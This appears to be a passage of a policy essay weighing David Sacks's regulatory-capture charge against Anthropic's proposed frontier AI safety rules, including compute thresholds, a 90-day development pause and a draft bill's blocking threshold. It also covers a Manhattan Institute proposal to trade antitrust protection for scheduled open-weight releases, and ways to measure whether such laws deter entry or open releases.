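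The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helped build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, called the plan regulatory capture, in which an industry or company turns regulation to its own advantage.

Sacks had made the same charge in August. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks believes Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, harming start-ups and open-source models. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. He pointed to exemptions for companies with low revenue or low spending on training, and for less capable models.

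Whether that reply succeeds depends on where the law sets its threshold. A draft bill that Anthropic had written for Congress leaked in October. It treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he repeated on 30 November that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the computation used to train leading models.

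Sacks is right about that threshold if it stands alone. At the prices assumed earlier, it would cover a company that spent $14 million on computation, and many start-ups can raise that much. But this is a reason to change the number or add a revenue test, not to reject the rest of the plan. California and New York already apply their main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Start-ups below such a threshold could still be affected if large customers began asking every supplier for documents that the law requires only from large ones.

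Thresholds also don't help every entrant. A start-up selling a cheap model for customer service may never reach the frontier, but Anthropic's most threatening challenger is a company about to reach it. Under Amodei's plan, that company would need safeguards to match its model's abilities before it could continue. Anthropic reached its present level without such a law, so later arrivals would face a requirement that it didn't. This barrier may be worth having if the abilities are dangerous, but a threshold can't remove it for the companies that cross the threshold.

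Safety laws could also block open-weight releases. Suppose regulators decide that a model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability needs safeguards that resist removal. A hosted model might pass, but with present methods an open-weight model of any size from any developer would fail. An exemption for small companies would not help larger developers release open weights. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights while addressing their particular risks, and in July he asked for the same tests for open and closed models. Open models can still fail those tests more often, so he would have to say which abilities make an open release unacceptable.

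Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. If all leading developers had to wait 90 days, Anthropic could keep its lead, much as it would under an agreed pause. But if smaller developers were exempt, they could use the 90 days to catch up, and Anthropic would lose more than they would.

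Other evidence fits the charge less well. Anthropic's draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Safety advocates complained that this would make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A high threshold for blocking models suits a company that wants few restrictions on itself, but it also means fewer restrictions on its competitors.

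Either side could cite Amodei's position on state laws. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company that mainly wanted to escape regulation would probably ask for one weak federal law that overrode the states. But if many states wrote different laws, compliance would cost more, and large companies could afford it more easily than small ones.

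Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it understates the risk at the frontier, where there are only a handful of companies and losing one would matter. The charge of regulatory capture is a good reason to examine the thresholds, but it doesn't justify dismissing the safety argument, because a law can benefit Anthropic and still prevent a disaster.

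### A safe harbour in return for open weights

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy brief from October 2026, proposes giving American laboratories antitrust protection for cooperating on security if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The brief argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and hard to plan around.

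The proposal avoids both problems with safety laws. It doesn't impose a cost on start-ups, since companies choose whether to join, and its safety condition applies before release, when the developer can still meet it. It would also help hosting companies, which could compete to offer the American models. But it might hurt small developers that sell their own models, as Kimi K3 apparently hurt Z.AI and MiniMax.

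The schedule and the evaluation could easily conflict. If a model fails, the company should not publish it, but someone has to decide whether the company keeps its antitrust protection. If failing doesn't affect the protection, a company that dislikes publishing weights has little reason to build a model that passes, but if failing ends the protection, the company will press the evaluators to approve the model. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting the company publish an older or less capable model instead, though they would have to set a minimum capability to rule out useless models.

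The trade would also make safety cooperation harder, because two companies that only want to warn each other about a dangerous fault would have to promise future releases to get protection. It would be better to protect such warnings unconditionally and ask for open weights only in return for broader cooperation, such as joint action against distillation.

### How to tell whether a law reduced entry or releases

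Companies stopping just short of a law's threshold for training compute would be better evidence that the law is a barrier than a start-up's complaint that it is expensive, which doesn't prove that the law kept anyone out. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and 20 new developers cross it in the year before the law takes effect but only 12 do in the year after. If the number stopping slightly below it rose from 5 to 13 over the same period, that would suggest that developers are avoiding the law. If that number fell too, investors might have lost interest in training models.

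Researchers would also need to know how much developers actually spend on compliance. They could ask developers for the figures, compare them with the money each has raised, and check whether companies that abandoned training had blamed the law before anyone asked them why. Comparing California with another state would reveal little, because a developer in Texas that offers its model to Californians may have the same duties as one in San Francisco.

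The clearest evidence that a safety law deters weight releases would be a developer publishing a model everywhere except where the law applies. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it released Llama models that could process images but withheld them from users based in the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation. Meta objected mainly to privacy law and its effect on training with Europeans' data, so this is evidence that European regulation can reduce access to open weights, but not that the AI Act did.

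Moonshot published K3 after California's SB 53 took effect, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3 after the European Commission gained its power to fine developers. Both companies are Chinese and may expect little enforcement, so their releases are weak evidence of how these laws affect American companies. Meta's decision to launch Muse Spark without open weights in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect, is also weak evidence that the law discourages open release. SB 53 applies to closed models as well, so keeping the weights private didn't spare Meta any of its main duties.
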